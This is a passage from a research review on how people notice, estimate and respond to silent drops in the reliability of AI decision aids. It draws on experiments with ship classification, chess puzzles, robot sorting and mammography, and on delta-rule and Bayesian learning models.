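That is surprisingly good, since participants had to learn the aid's old reliability from about 60 cases, while the counter in this example is given it. One possible explanation is that the experimenters fixed the number of errors in each phase. If a 90% reliable aid makes exactly 6 errors in 60 training cases, participants get a more accurate picture of its reliability than they would if the number of errors varied by chance.

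The group also did worse than its typical member. According to the model, participants on average made false reports in about 18% of unchanged scenarios with the 90% aid and detected about 86% of the drops to 80%. An observer with a cutoff of 13 errors would make false reports 20% of the time and detect 97% of those drops. Much of the shortfall comes from differences between people, because those who reported a change too readily made many false reports, while those who were very reluctant missed real drops.

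People's failure to notice the 5-point losses is weak evidence about their abilities. After 100 cases, even the ideal observer has odds of only about 3 to 1 that an aid's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 85%. A participant could reasonably have seen every error and reported nothing. An organisation can't catch a drop this small within 100 cases by making its staff more vigilant, because the cases don't contain enough information.

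### Judging after a handful of cases

People do much worse when they can decide how much evidence to collect. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024), 20 students watched a robot arm in virtual reality sort objects into two bins. The robot put 25%, 50% or 75% of them in the correct bin. Students pressed a button when they felt they understood how reliable the robot was, after which its reliability could rise, fall or stay the same. They pressed a second button when they noticed a change, and again when they were confident of the new level. Finally, they said whether reliability had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

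Students answered correctly about 67% of the time when the aid's reliability had changed by 50 points and 48% of the time when it had changed by 25. When it had not changed, they were correct only 36% of the time, about what they would have scored by guessing at random among the three answers. In almost two-thirds of these trials, they reported a change that had not happened.

The median student was confident after seeing the robot sort only five to seven objects. An ideal observer who wants odds of 100 to 1 needs to see about 8 objects to detect a fall in accuracy from 75% to 25%, and about 32 to detect a fall from 75% to 50%. For the smaller fall, the students answered after a median of 7 objects, when the odds would be about 3 to 1.

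Students took a median of about 15 to 16 seconds to decide if the robot had changed, regardless of whether it had got better, got worse or stayed the same. If they had been waiting for enough evidence, they should have noticed large changes sooner than small ones, but Furuya and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Students who watched for longer before deciding were right more often.

Furuya and colleagues conclude that the students did worse than someone who simply counted successes. In one comparison, the robot's success rate rises from 50% to 75%, and the counter watches six objects and looks for at least four successes. The counter would be right 83% of the time, while the students were right 50% of the time. But some of these comparisons overstate how well counting works. For a fall from 75% to 25%, the counter looks for three or fewer successes in five. This rule would detect the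 fall 98% of the time, but it would also report a fall in 37% of trials where the robot's success rate was still 75%.

The setting may have encouraged students to answer too quickly. Each student completed 37 trials, each trial ended when they answered, and there was no penalty for a wrong answer. Most trials also involved a change, so students had reason to expect one. Even so, the result suggests that when users say an aid has "got worse lately", they may be judging from very few cases.

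### Errors that users never see

Users can only treat an error as evidence if they recognise it as an error. False alarms are easier to recognise than misses because they direct the user to a particular place. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), an AI highlighted people in railway scenes, and its false alarms highlighted objects such as safety vests and posters showing people. Anyone who looks at a highlighted poster can see the mistake. When the AI fails to highlight a person, the viewer has to find that person without help to know that the AI made an error.

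In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), participants found the AI's misses much harder to spot than its false alarms. False alarms rarely misled them, as they could easily tell whether the marked spot contained a fault. But in one condition, where the AI did not explain its verdicts, they overlooked 43.1% of the faults that the AI had missed. In those cases, they had no way of knowing that the AI had made a mistake.

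When some errors go unnoticed, even an ideal observer needs more cases to detect a decline. Suppose all of an aid's errors are misses and its user notices only 57% of them. If the aid's reliability falls from 90% to 80%, the error rate that the user sees rises from about 5.7% to 11.4%. An ideal observer would then need about 194 cases to reach odds of 100 to 1 that the aid has got worse, instead of the 104 needed if every error were noticed.

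But false alarms are not always easy to recognise. Many earlier studies found that they do more harm than misses, and the quality control study attributes its different result to its simple images. Its participants only had to see whether there was something at the marked spot. With more complex images, people also have to work out what they are looking at, and the aid's mark can influence that judgement. If the radiologist's aid marks a harmless shadow, she may come to see it as a tumour and count the false alarm as a success. The reanalysis by Tan and colleagues can't show which type of error leads people to notice a decline sooner, because it pools the two.

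*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, March 2026) examines how people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability depend on how much experience they have with the aid and how noticeable its errors are. In the calculation above, experience determines how many cases a user can judge from, and noticeability determines how many of the errors in those cases the user can count. The study does not examine whether people notice a change in reliability.

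Many users never learn which of the aid's answers were wrong. *Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025) cites 2009 research that found people are insensitive to a system's reliability unless they have an accurate description of it or feedback about it. Competing tasks can also keep users from checking the aid's answers. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found this in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not fix it.

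People who start checking an aid less often can completely miss a decline in its reliability. Suppose a radiologist examines every scan herself and recognises all 10 of the aid's errors in every 100 scans. As she comes to trust the aid, she starts examining only half of the scans. If the aid's reliability then falls to 80%, it makes 20 errors in every 100 scans, but she still sees only about 10 of them. To notice the decline, she would have to compare the errors she found with the number of scans she checked, and few people keep track of that number.

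### Seeing errors without suspecting a change

Other users see the errors but do not conclude that the aid has changed. They may forget earlier errors, blame each one on a difficult case, or assume that the aid is still good and the errors are a run of bad luck. The second officer of the Royal Majesty similarly assumed that the radar had missed the buoy when he failed to see it.

A user who sees the errors but doesn't infer that the aid has got worse looks the same as one who misses the errors, since neither reports anything. An experimenter can tell them apart by asking after each case whether the aid was right and, separately, whether it has got worse. Suppose the aid makes 20 errors in 100 cases. A participant who marks 19 of them and still says the aid is 90% accurate has failed to draw the inference, while one who marks only 10 and says the same has drawn a sensible conclusion from what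 they saw. Tan, Xu and Ma had their participants check each output as well as report failures, but the reanalysis uses only the case at which each participant first reported a failure, so it can't show how many of the silent participants had overlooked errors.

Someone who overlooks errors needs more checks or better feedback, while someone who sees them may only need a running count. *Effects of indicating failure odds and smoothed outputs on human failure detection* reports an experiment on the second kind of help. Operators watched for failures by comparing a system's output with that of a model running alongside it, and giving them estimates of the odds of a failure could improve their detection. Such a display calculates what an ideal observer would, but it needs a trustworthy source for each error. On the Royal Majesty, the officers compared the GPS position with a chart they had plotted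 from the GPS, so a running count of the differences would have stayed at zero.

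## How people revise their estimate of the aid

A user can lower their estimate of an aid without concluding that it has changed. Ben, the pharmacist in the earlier example, lowered his from 95% to 85% in this way. Researchers can observe this decline only if they keep asking people for an estimate while the aid gets worse.

### Estimates after every case

In three experiments at the University of Western Australia, 260 students classified ships with the help of an aid. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) report the first experiment in *The perception of automation reliability and acceptance of automated advice* and the other two in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (2022).

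For each ship, a student used a set of rules to choose one of six types, such as "cargo vessel", and rated their confidence in the choice. They then saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. The next screen showed the correct answer beside the student's and the aid's. On the same screen, the student moved a slider to answer "what is the probability that the automation's next classification will be correct?"

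In most groups the aid's reliability changed during the session, and nobody warned the students.

| Experiment | Group | The aid's reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 90% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 |
| 1 | Low | 60% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 |
| 2 | Start high | 95% and 55% by turns, changing every 40 ships |
| 2 | Start low | 55% and 95% by turns, changing every 40 ships |
| 2 | Constant | 75% for 160 ships |
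| 3 | Large, medium or small drop | 90% for 40 ships, then 30%, 50% or 70% for 40, then 90% for 80 |

The first group's situation is closest to silent degradation, because the aid got worse and stayed worse. In the third experiment, the drops were larger but temporary, and the students read at the start that the aid had been 90% reliable.

Students in the first experiment initially underestimated the aid's reliability. After its reliability changed to 75%, both groups' estimates moved towards 75% but did not reach it, even though 80 ships remained. In the later experiments, a period of low reliability continued to lower estimates after the aid had recovered.

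Estimates also depended heavily on the latest outcome, and students gave lower ones immediately after the aid had been wrong. This was a mistake in this task, though students could not have known it, because after the change in the first experiment the aid was right on exactly six ships in every block of eight. If it was wrong on the first ship of a block, it would be right on six of the remaining seven (86%), compared with five of seven (71%) if it was right on the first. Outside the laboratory, errors often come in runs because something has broken, and in those cases users are usually correct to lower their estimate after an error.

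### Three ways to learn from the same outcomes

Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, used these estimates to study how people learn. They excluded 20 students who barely engaged with the slider, for example by leaving it at its starting position more than half the time. They fitted eight models to the answers of each of the other 240 students. Three of the models are the most relevant to a drop in quality.

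Suppose an aid has been right on 180 of 200 cases. Its reliability then falls to 30%, and it is right on 12 of the next 40.

The first model describes a Bayesian learner who assumes that the aid's reliability never changes. This learner starts with a belief that is worth a few imaginary cases, then adds up the real ones. If the imaginary cases are few enough to ignore, the estimate is simply the number of correct answers divided by the number of cases:

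estimate = (180 + 12) / (200 + 40) = 80%

Every case counts equally, however old it is, so the 200 good cases keep the estimate high for a long time. It would not fall to 60% until the learner had seen 200 cases at the lower level. After 2,000 good cases instead of 200, the same 40 bad ones would leave the estimate at about 89%.

The second model is the delta rule, which psychologists use to describe many kinds of learning. After each case, the estimate moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest outcome:

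new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.03, a single error lowers an estimate of 90% to 87.3%. Each new case reduces the weight of all earlier cases by 3%, so about half of the total weight rests on the last 23 cases.

Averaged over the possible orders of right and wrong answers, the distance between the estimate and the aid's true reliability shrinks by a factor of 1 − α with each case. After 40 cases at 30%, a learner who started at 90% is at

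0.30 + 0.60 × 0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 48%

This estimate is much closer to the truth than 80%, but still 18 points too high. The learner updates at the same slow rate when the aid recovers. If the aid returns to 90%, the learner's estimate is only about 78% after 40 more cases and 86% after 80. A bad spell can therefore have a lasting effect even if people don't hold a grudge against the aid.

A single learning rate can't make estimates both quick to adjust and steady. With a rate of 0.35, the estimate falls to about 37% within five cases, but the learner also overreacts to errors from an aid that hasn't changed. One error takes the estimate from 90% to 58.5%, and over a long run with an aid that stays 90% accurate, the estimate varies around the true value with a standard deviation of about 14 points. With a rate of 0.03, the standard deviation is only about 4 points, but the estimate falls more slowly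 when the aid gets worse.

The third model, the two-speed delta rule (Strickland and colleagues call it "two-kernel"), combines the two rates. The learner keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, and updates both after every case. The learner reports the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than a threshold. The learner takes a difference that large as a sign that the aid has changed, and reports the fast estimate instead.

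In the group whose aid fell from 90% to 75%, the average slow rate was 0.03, the average fast rate 0.35 and the average threshold 31 points. If a learner with these values starts with both estimates at 90%, one error lowers the slow estimate to 87% and the fast one to 58%. The 29-point gap is below the threshold, so the learner reports the slow estimate, 87%. A second error in a row lowers the estimates to 85% and 38%. The gap is now above the threshold, so the learner reports the fast estimate, 38%. If the aid is right on the next case, the fast estimate rises to 60%, the gap falls below the threshold, and the learner reports the slow estimate again, which is still 85%.

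The table follows the example for 40 cases, assuming that the estimates move exactly as they would on average.

| Cases since the fall to 30% | Bayesian, constant reliability | Delta rule, rate 0.03 | Delta rule, rate 0.35 | Two-speed rule reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 89% | 82% | 37% | 37% |
| 10 | 87% | 74% | 31% | 31% |
| 20 | 85% | 63% | 30% | 30% |
| 40 | 80% | 48% | 30% | 48% |

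The last column rises again because the two-speed rule depends on the gap between the two estimates, not on the aid's accuracy. After about 22 cases, the slow estimate has fallen far enough for the learner to return to it, although it is still too high. In a real session, the reported estimate would jump between the two whenever errors or successes cluster.

An ideal observer who knew both reliability levels would need only about five cases to reach odds of 100 to 1 that such a large fall had occurred. The Bayesian learner in the first column has enough evidence to detect the fall sooner, but a wrong assumption slows it down.

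### Which model fits best

Strickland and colleagues compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a model for matching the data and penalises it for each extra parameter. The two-speed rule receives a larger penalty than the ordinary delta rule because it has four learning parameters instead of two.

The two-speed rule scored best in seven of the eight groups. In the eighth, which started with a 55% aid, the best model was one in which people recall a single past case and base their answer on it. That result came largely from one student with unusual answers, and the two-speed rule scored best when the researchers excluded this student.

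The ordinary delta rule also did fairly well. It fell short mainly because any learning rate high enough to reproduce the strong effect of the latest outcome was too high to reproduce the slower drift towards the aid's true reliability.

The Bayesian model that assumes constant reliability did badly in every group. In two groups, the one with the small drop and the one whose aid stayed at 75% throughout, it scored worse than a model in which people never revise their estimate. The model's assumption was true for the second of these groups, but students there kept reacting to the latest outcome anyway.

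This makes silent degradation less worrying. If people learned like the Bayesian model, they would hardly notice an aid getting worse after years of good service. Strickland and colleagues similarly point out that if an aid were attacked, someone who gives recent cases extra weight could adapt quickly despite long experience of good performance.

But none of the students had such experience. The longest sessions had 160 ships, and the radiologist in the earlier examples would read that many scans in eight working days. Strickland and colleagues suggest that experts who are confident about an aid may have less reason to keep updating, and may revise their estimate only after a notable event. This pattern fits another of their eight models, "if it ain't broke", in which the learner keeps the same estimate until the evidence against it passes a threshold, then makes a sudden and possibly large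 correction based on the cases since the apparent change. Studies that support this model tend to include thousands of cases per person.

### People who hardly revise at all

Group averages hide large differences between people. For 83% of the students, one of the models was clearly better than the rest. The two-speed rule was the best model for 17% to 48% of these students, depending on the group, and the ordinary delta rule for 5% to 22%. "If it ain't broke" best described 37% of the students whose aid started at 95% reliability and then alternated between 55% and 95%. These students reacted little to the latest outcome but followed the longer swings in the aid's reliability.

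Other students did not seem to learn. The best model of their answers was a constant estimate with random variation around it. Strickland and colleagues report that 7–47% of students fit this pattern, depending on the group, but their table lists 4% for the group with the largest drop.

In the third experiment, the share depended strongly on the size of the drop:

| The aid's reliability during the drop | Clearly classified students best described as not updating |
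|---|---|
| 30% | 4% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 70% | 47% |

These percentages rest on small numbers. They correspond to 1 student out of 23, 6 out of 23 and 9 out of 19.

A student in the last row may still have taken the aid's errors into account. If someone's answers vary by 10 points from case to case and their underlying estimate falls by only 5, a simpler model in which the estimate doesn't fall at all may score better. The fitted slow rate in this group averaged 0.01, and a learner at that rate would close only about a third of the gap in 40 cases. Strickland and colleagues point out that some students may also have stopped trying. Others may have kept their estimate at the 90% they had read about at the start.

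All three explanations predict that, in a real workplace, a substantial minority of users will give about the same estimate of the aid after a modest and temporary drop in its performance as they did before. The experiments may understate the size of this minority, because the researchers excluded the 20 students who had engaged least with the slider, and because the students had no competing tasks to keep them from tracking the aid.

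### Slow with a new system, fast with a familiar one

The students in the ship experiments gave recent outcomes more weight than a Bayesian learner with a constant aid would. A more recent experiment seems to show the opposite, because people revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as Bayes' rule required (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*).

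The 240 participants used a simulated AI assistant for three tasks in random order: finding grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten cases, and the assistant was right in 30% of the grammar cases, 60% of the travel cases and 90% of the picture cases. For each case, participants either answered themselves or handed it to the assistant, saw the correct answer, and then estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

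How far someone should revise an estimate after one case depends on how firmly they held it. To measure this, the researchers also asked participants before each task what they would believe if the assistant's next answer were correct, and what they would believe if it were incorrect. Suppose someone starts at 70% and says they would go to 73% after a correct answer and 63% after an incorrect one. For a Bayesian, these answers imply a starting belief with the weight of nine imaginary cases. If the assistant then errs, the estimate should drop by 7 points. A person who revises at half the Bayesian rate lowers it by about 3.5 points.

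The length of people's experience with the aid helps reconcile the two results. A Bayesian learner who assumes the aid's reliability is constant learns quickly at first and then more and more slowly. If the starting belief is worth nine cases, the first real case moves the estimate 10% of the way to the outcome, the tenth moves it about 5%, and each new case after 200 moves it only about 0.5%. Someone who always moves 3% of the way is therefore slower than the Bayesian during the first ten cases and about six times as fast after 200, so the same person can seem stubborn with a new system and seem to overreact with a familiar one.

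In the study by Biswas and colleagues, the assistant's reliability stayed the same within each task and participants could see when the task changed, so the study did not test silent degradation. Even so, participants whose estimate of the assistant was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Someone who moved from the picture questions to the grammar task thus began by overestimating an assistant that was now wrong 70% of the time. If a general-purpose AI gets worse at one kind of work, people may likewise overestimate it there because of its record at another.

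### Trust ratings

Many studies ask people how much they trust an aid instead of how often they think it is right. Trust ratings can reflect large differences in quality. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026), the same participants gave higher trust ratings after watching a 90% reliable model than after watching a 60% reliable one. But they saw the two levels of reliability in separate conditions, and trust ratings do not always change when the reliability of a single aid changes gradually.

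Rittenberg and colleagues (2024) gave two groups 300 trials with an aid whose reliability fell from 100% to 50% for one group and rose from 50% to 100% for the other. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) report in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* that trust fell in both groups. Participants with more confidence in their own ability changed their trust more as the aid's reliability changed. The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University, which ran the experiment, adds that trust in the improving aid was still falling when its reliability had reached 100%.

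The lab's explanation is that people who start with a poor aid quickly learn to disregard it and then stop checking whether it has improved. Participants also received no direct feedback on their performance, so those who did not check had no other way to find out.

Even those who did check would have had little evidence of how accurate the aid was. Suppose a person is right on 70% of cases and can compare the aid's answers only with their own. If the errors are independent, the person agrees with an aid that guesses half the time and with a perfect aid 70% of the time. The aid's accuracy can therefore rise by 50 points while agreement rises by only 20, and the perfect aid still appears to be wrong in three cases out of ten. A decline is just as hard to see. This could explain why trust failed to recover, but not why it kept falling.

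Holland and colleagues repeated the experiment with a few changes, and trust did not change in either group. Their 80 participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange, answering before and after they saw the aid's recommendation. The aid's reliability rose or fell by 10 points every 50 images, and participants rated their trust every 10 images. Their use of the advice, unlike their trust, rose and fell with the aid's reliability. The fall in trust that Rittenberg and colleagues found with a declining aid is therefore not yet a dependable result. Holland and colleagues suspect that answering first may have changed how people saw the advice.

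In the first ship experiment, by contrast, the low group's aid improved from 60% to 75%, and the students' estimates rose, though not all the way. These students learned the correct answer after every ship, and they estimated a probability instead of rating their trust. Either difference could explain why they responded to the improvement, so it is too broad to conclude that trust is easy to lose and hard to regain.

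Other evidence suggests that bad experiences count for more than good ones. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), which studied how people adjust their trust from moment to moment, found that trust changed much more after an aid failed than after it succeeded. Biswas and colleagues also cite research on "algorithm aversion", in which a few visible errors reduced trust by more than Bayes' rule would justify.

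However, reacting more strongly to failures than to successes is not irrational in itself. Under the delta rule, an estimate of 90% falls by 0.9α after an error and rises by only 0.1α after a success. The error moves the estimate nine times as far because it is much more surprising. If the aid is right 90% of the time, these changes balance out in the long run. The Bayesian learner shows the same ninefold difference.

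People are biased against the aid only if they learn from errors at a higher rate than from successes. Suppose the rate for errors is twice the rate for successes. The average estimate of a 90% aid then settles at

0.9 / (0.9 + 2 × 0.1) ≈ 82%

and the estimate of a 50% aid at about 33%. Such a user would react faster to a drop in quality, and would also permanently underrate an aid that was working well. This could be one reason why the students in the first ship experiment underestimated their aid, but a low starting estimate would have the same effect. Even in the third experiment, where students had read that the aid was 90% reliable, the fitted starting estimates averaged only 77% to 84%.

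Starting expectations may also explain a figure that recurs in this research. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues suggest that people gain trust in a system if its accuracy is above about 70% and lose trust if it is below that. This could be because people expect a new system to be right about 70% of the time and adjust their trust when it does better or worse. The threshold would then depend on users' expectations, and it could be much higher after years with an aid that was right 95% of the time.

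### Whether the question itself prompts learning

The students estimated the aid's reliability up to 160 times, whereas the radiologist is not asked for an estimate after every scan. Answering so often may have made the students learn more than they otherwise would have, since they had to think about the aid's record each time. The question was about the very next case and appeared on the screen that showed whether the aid had just been right. Both features probably drew attention to the latest outcome.

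Asking people for an estimate is clearly not enough by itself to make them revise it. The students who never seemed to revise their estimates answered the question as often as everyone else, and the participants in the study by Holland and colleagues rated their trust 31 times with no overall change. But all groups in the ship experiments gave estimates equally often, so the results cannot show how much of the learning depended on the question.

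The way people give their answers also matters. Strickland and colleagues discuss an experiment by Gallistel and colleagues in which the slider stayed where the participant had last left it, so keeping an old answer took no effort. Estimates tended to stay the same for a while and then jump. A later reanalysis that accounted for the slider staying in place found that the delta rule or its two-speed version could explain the answers.

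In the ship experiments, the slider returned to 50% before each answer so that students had to make a fresh estimate. This may have pulled their answers towards 50%. If it moved each answer a fifth of the way from the student's real belief to 50%, a student who believed the aid was 90% reliable would answer 82%, and one who believed it was 30% reliable would answer 34%. The first student would seem too pessimistic about a good aid, and the second too slow to give up on a bad one. Both patterns resemble what Hutchinson and colleagues found. Strickland and colleagues repeated their analysis allowing for distorted answers, and the two-speed rule still performed best. This supports their choice of model, but the slider could still account for some of the apparent lag.

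An experiment could test whether asking people for frequent estimates makes them revise faster. Two groups would use an aid whose reliability drops by the same amount without warning. One group would estimate its reliability after every case, and the other only once, 40 cases after the drop. If the second group's estimate were higher than the first group's at that point, the published learning rates would overstate how quickly ordinary users revise their opinion of an aid that has got worse.

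## Whether people change what they do after a drop

A user may think less of an aid but still accept its advice as often as before. Their decisions improve only if they change how they use it. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which an AI assistant for chess puzzles suddenly became much worse.

### A chess assistant that fell from 80% to 20%

In the experiment described in *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence during an artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), 100 people who knew the rules of chess each solved 30 chess puzzles after three practice ones. For each puzzle, they chose a move on their own, saw the assistant's suggestion, and made a final move. They then learned whether the final move was advantageous, and rated the assistant's skill at chess and their own.

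For half the participants, the assistant's suggestions were good 80% of the time in the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time in the last ten. For the other half, the order was reversed. Nobody announced the change. A good suggestion was the best move the chess program Stockfish could find, and a bad one was its seventh-best, which was always disadvantageous.

Participants gained 5 points for a good final move, lost 5 for a bad one, and won a cash bonus if they finished with more than 40 points. A person who accepted every suggestion from the declining assistant would have had 60 points after 20 puzzles, then lost 30 over the last ten and missed the bonus.

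*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed the data. The table shows the results for the group whose assistant got worse, next to the score of someone who always accepted its suggestions.

| Puzzles | Good final moves | Always accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20, before the drop | 69.6% | 80% |
| 21–25, just after it | 20.8% | 20% |
| 26–30 | 32.8% | 20% |

In the first five puzzles after the drop, participants did about as well as if they had accepted every suggestion. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because they had no sign of the change when they made their 21st move. Even an ideal observer who knew the assistant's success rates before and after the drop would need five or six puzzles to reach odds of 100 to 1 that it had got worse.

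The moves participants chose before seeing a suggestion did not show the same disruption. The participants had not become worse at chess, so the loss came from how they responded to the advice.

Liu describes the 12-point rise over the last five puzzles as partial adaptation. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 19 points, so chance differences in who took part are unlikely to explain the rise. But it is a simple difference between two sets of five puzzles, and the last five may have been easier or included more of the assistant's few good suggestions.

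Liu compared the two groups to measure the effect of the drop as a whole while allowing for differences between puzzles. But the other group's assistant improved at the same moment, and no group had an assistant that stayed the same, so the effect of the decline looks larger than it would in a comparison with a steady assistant.

### Measuring loss and recovery

Liu's measure expresses a person's performance after a drop as a fraction of their performance before it. If someone made good decisions at a rate of q₀ before the drop and qₖ in the k-th block of cases after it, the fraction for that block is

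pₖ = qₖ / q₀

The deepest loss is 1 minus the lowest of these fractions. A second figure, functional resilience, also takes account of how long the loss lasts:

FR = 1 − average of (1 − pₖ)

A block in which the person does better than before counts as no loss, so it can't make up for a bad one.

Suppose two people both fall to half of their earlier performance. One recovers fully after the first of ten blocks, and the other never recovers. Their deepest loss is the same, 0.5, but the first has an FR of 0.95 and the second an FR of 0.5.

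In the chess experiment, the two fractions were 20.8/69.6, or about 0.30, and 32.8/69.6, or about 0.47. The deepest loss was therefore 0.70, and FR was 0.385, meaning that participants kept on average a little under two-fifths of their earlier performance during the last ten puzzles. If the baseline is all 20 puzzles before the drop instead of only the last ten before it, FR rises to 0.443. That figure implies that participants made good final moves in only about 51% of the first ten puzzles, so they had been improving until the assistant failed.

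Liu also compared each person's last five puzzles with their own baseline. Four of the 48 people he included (8.3%) got back to at least 90% of their baseline. He left out the other two people in this group because they had made good moves in fewer than 30% of the baseline puzzles, and dividing by a small number gives unstable results.

That figure is less damning than it sounds, because few people could have reached the target by adapting. Someone with a baseline of 70% needs to score at least 63%, which takes four good moves out of five. A player who ignored the assistant and found a good move half the time would do so only about 19% of the time.

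The baseline also includes the benefit of the aid's good suggestions before the drop, which users can't restore by changing what they do. The radiologist in the earlier examples was right 92% of the time when the aid was 90% accurate, but could be right at most about 81% of the time after its accuracy fell to 60%. Even with a perfect response, she would keep only 88% of her earlier performance and would not meet Liu's 90% threshold for recovery. FR is therefore better suited to comparing two groups who face the same drop, for example with different displays, than to judging whether one group responded well.

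### What participants could have achieved alone

A fairer comparison is with how often participants would have found a good move by themselves. Liu reports that the drop did not disrupt their unaided moves, but does not say how many of those moves were good. *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions*, the dataset that accompanies Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), records whether each unaided move was advantageous, so a researcher could calculate the rate directly.

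The published averages allow a rough estimate. Suppose participants use the assistant's suggestion in a share a of puzzles and their own move in the rest, whether or not the suggestion is good. If their own moves are good at a rate of u and the assistant's at a rate of r, the rate of good final moves is

u(1 − a) + r × a

Participants solved 69.6% of the puzzles before the drop, when the assistant was right 80% of the time, and 20.8% of the five puzzles after it, when the assistant was right 20% of the time. If they followed the assistant just as often after the drop, and were just as accurate when they didn't follow it, then they followed it about 81% of the time and solved about 24% of the puzzles on which they didn't. If they instead stopped following it at once, they solved 20.8% of the puzzles on their own after the drop.

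On this estimate, participants would have found good moves in only 21% to 24% of puzzles by ignoring the assistant, hardly more than by accepting every suggestion, so their scores in the first five puzzles after the drop can't show whether they changed their behaviour. Only the share of suggestions they accepted could show that. Their scores later rose to 33%. If the puzzles and suggestions were typical, participants could have reached that level only by accepting good suggestions more readily than bad ones.

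But the estimate depends on one in five suggestions being good in the first five puzzles. If all five were bad and participants followed half of them, they would have needed an unaided rate of about 42% to score as they did. In that case, someone who ignored the assistant would have made twice as many good moves. We can't tell from the averages whether participants gave up good moves of their own to follow the assistant or would have found few without it.

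Ten puzzles are also too few to show where behaviour would have settled. A person who updates at the slow rate found in the ship experiments, 3% of the way after each case, would have moved only about a quarter of the way to a new estimate by the end of the session. With more puzzles, the participants might have kept improving, levelled off, or stopped using the assistant. Their response to a 60-point fall is also weak evidence of how they would respond to a 10-point fall, which they would have had little chance of noticing in ten puzzles.

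### Blaming oneself for the assistant's mistakes

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, poor suggestions lowered the chess players' confidence in themselves as well as in the aid, and their self-confidence drove their decisions to accept or reject advice.

This could make a bad assistant harder to give up, because people who doubt their own judgement have more reason to take advice. A second project summary, Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, describes a vicious cycle in which people blame themselves for the AI's poor performance and keep relying on its guidance.

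The feedback in the experiment made this mistake easy to make. Suppose a participant chooses a good move, switches to a bad suggestion, and reads that the final move was disadvantageous, but never learns that the first choice was good. They can tell that the suggestion was bad, but they may conclude that they don't play well enough to judge suggestions, and rely on the next one even more.

In a similar study from the same laboratory, people designed a truss, a framework of bars like those in a bridge, and tried to make it strong for its weight. An AI suggested changes, and the quality of its suggestions shifted without warning. Poor performance affected designers' confidence in the AI, but good performance did not. Their confidence in themselves was stable at first, then fell when the AI's accuracy changed, even if the AI had improved.

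In the truss study, users' confidence in the aid and their confidence in themselves affected acceptance in opposite directions. A drop in quality could therefore reduce acceptance by lowering confidence in the aid and increase it by lowering self-confidence. Because these effects partly cancel, someone whose opinion of the aid had clearly fallen might still accept nearly as much of its advice as before. This is an inference from the pattern of confidence, and the laboratory's summary gives no acceptance rates to confirm it.

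### Trust and reliance can move separately

In the blue and orange experiment by Holland and colleagues, trust stayed flat while the aid got better or worse. The researchers measured reliance, which they call dependence, by counting how often participants switched answers on images where their first answer differed from the aid's.

In the group with the declining aid, reliance fell by about 3 percentage points per block of 50 images, or about 15 points over the whole session, while the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50%. In the other group, reliance rose by about 2 points per block. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. Trust and reliance therefore did not change together, so a hospital that surveyed its staff's trust in an aid could miss a change in how they used it.

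It is less certain that participants were adapting, because people can switch to the aid's answer less often without changing how they decide when to switch. A perfect aid disagrees with people only when they are wrong, and people tend to be less sure of their wrong answers. As the aid gets worse, more of its disagreements are with right answers, which people hold more firmly.

For example, suppose a person is right on 70% of images without help. When the aid disagrees, they switch to its answer 60% of the time if their own answer was wrong and 40% if it was right. With a perfect aid, they switch in 60% of disagreements. With an aid that is right half the time, their own answer is right in 70% of disagreements, so they switch in 46%. Reliance has fallen by 14 points, about as much as in the experiment, though the person uses advice as before. These switching rates are invented, and the real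 gap between them may be smaller, because the images were so close to evenly split that people may have been about equally unsure of every answer. A direct test would compare reliance on images where participants reported the same confidence.

Final accuracy also rose and fell with the aid's reliability, but this is even weaker evidence that people adapted, because the same would happen to anyone who followed a fixed share of the advice.

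The participants got no feedback on their answers, so a small response is understandable. They did have a hint that something might change, because the task presented each block as a soil survey at a new site. The researchers also excluded 59 of the 139 people they recruited for giving first answers that were too close to guessing. The 80 who remained were probably more attentive than the average user of the same aid.

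### Radiologists who receive wrong suggestions

Professionals might resist bad advice better than online volunteers do. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested the categories, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

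Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the radiologists' accuracy by experience.

| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more often than not.

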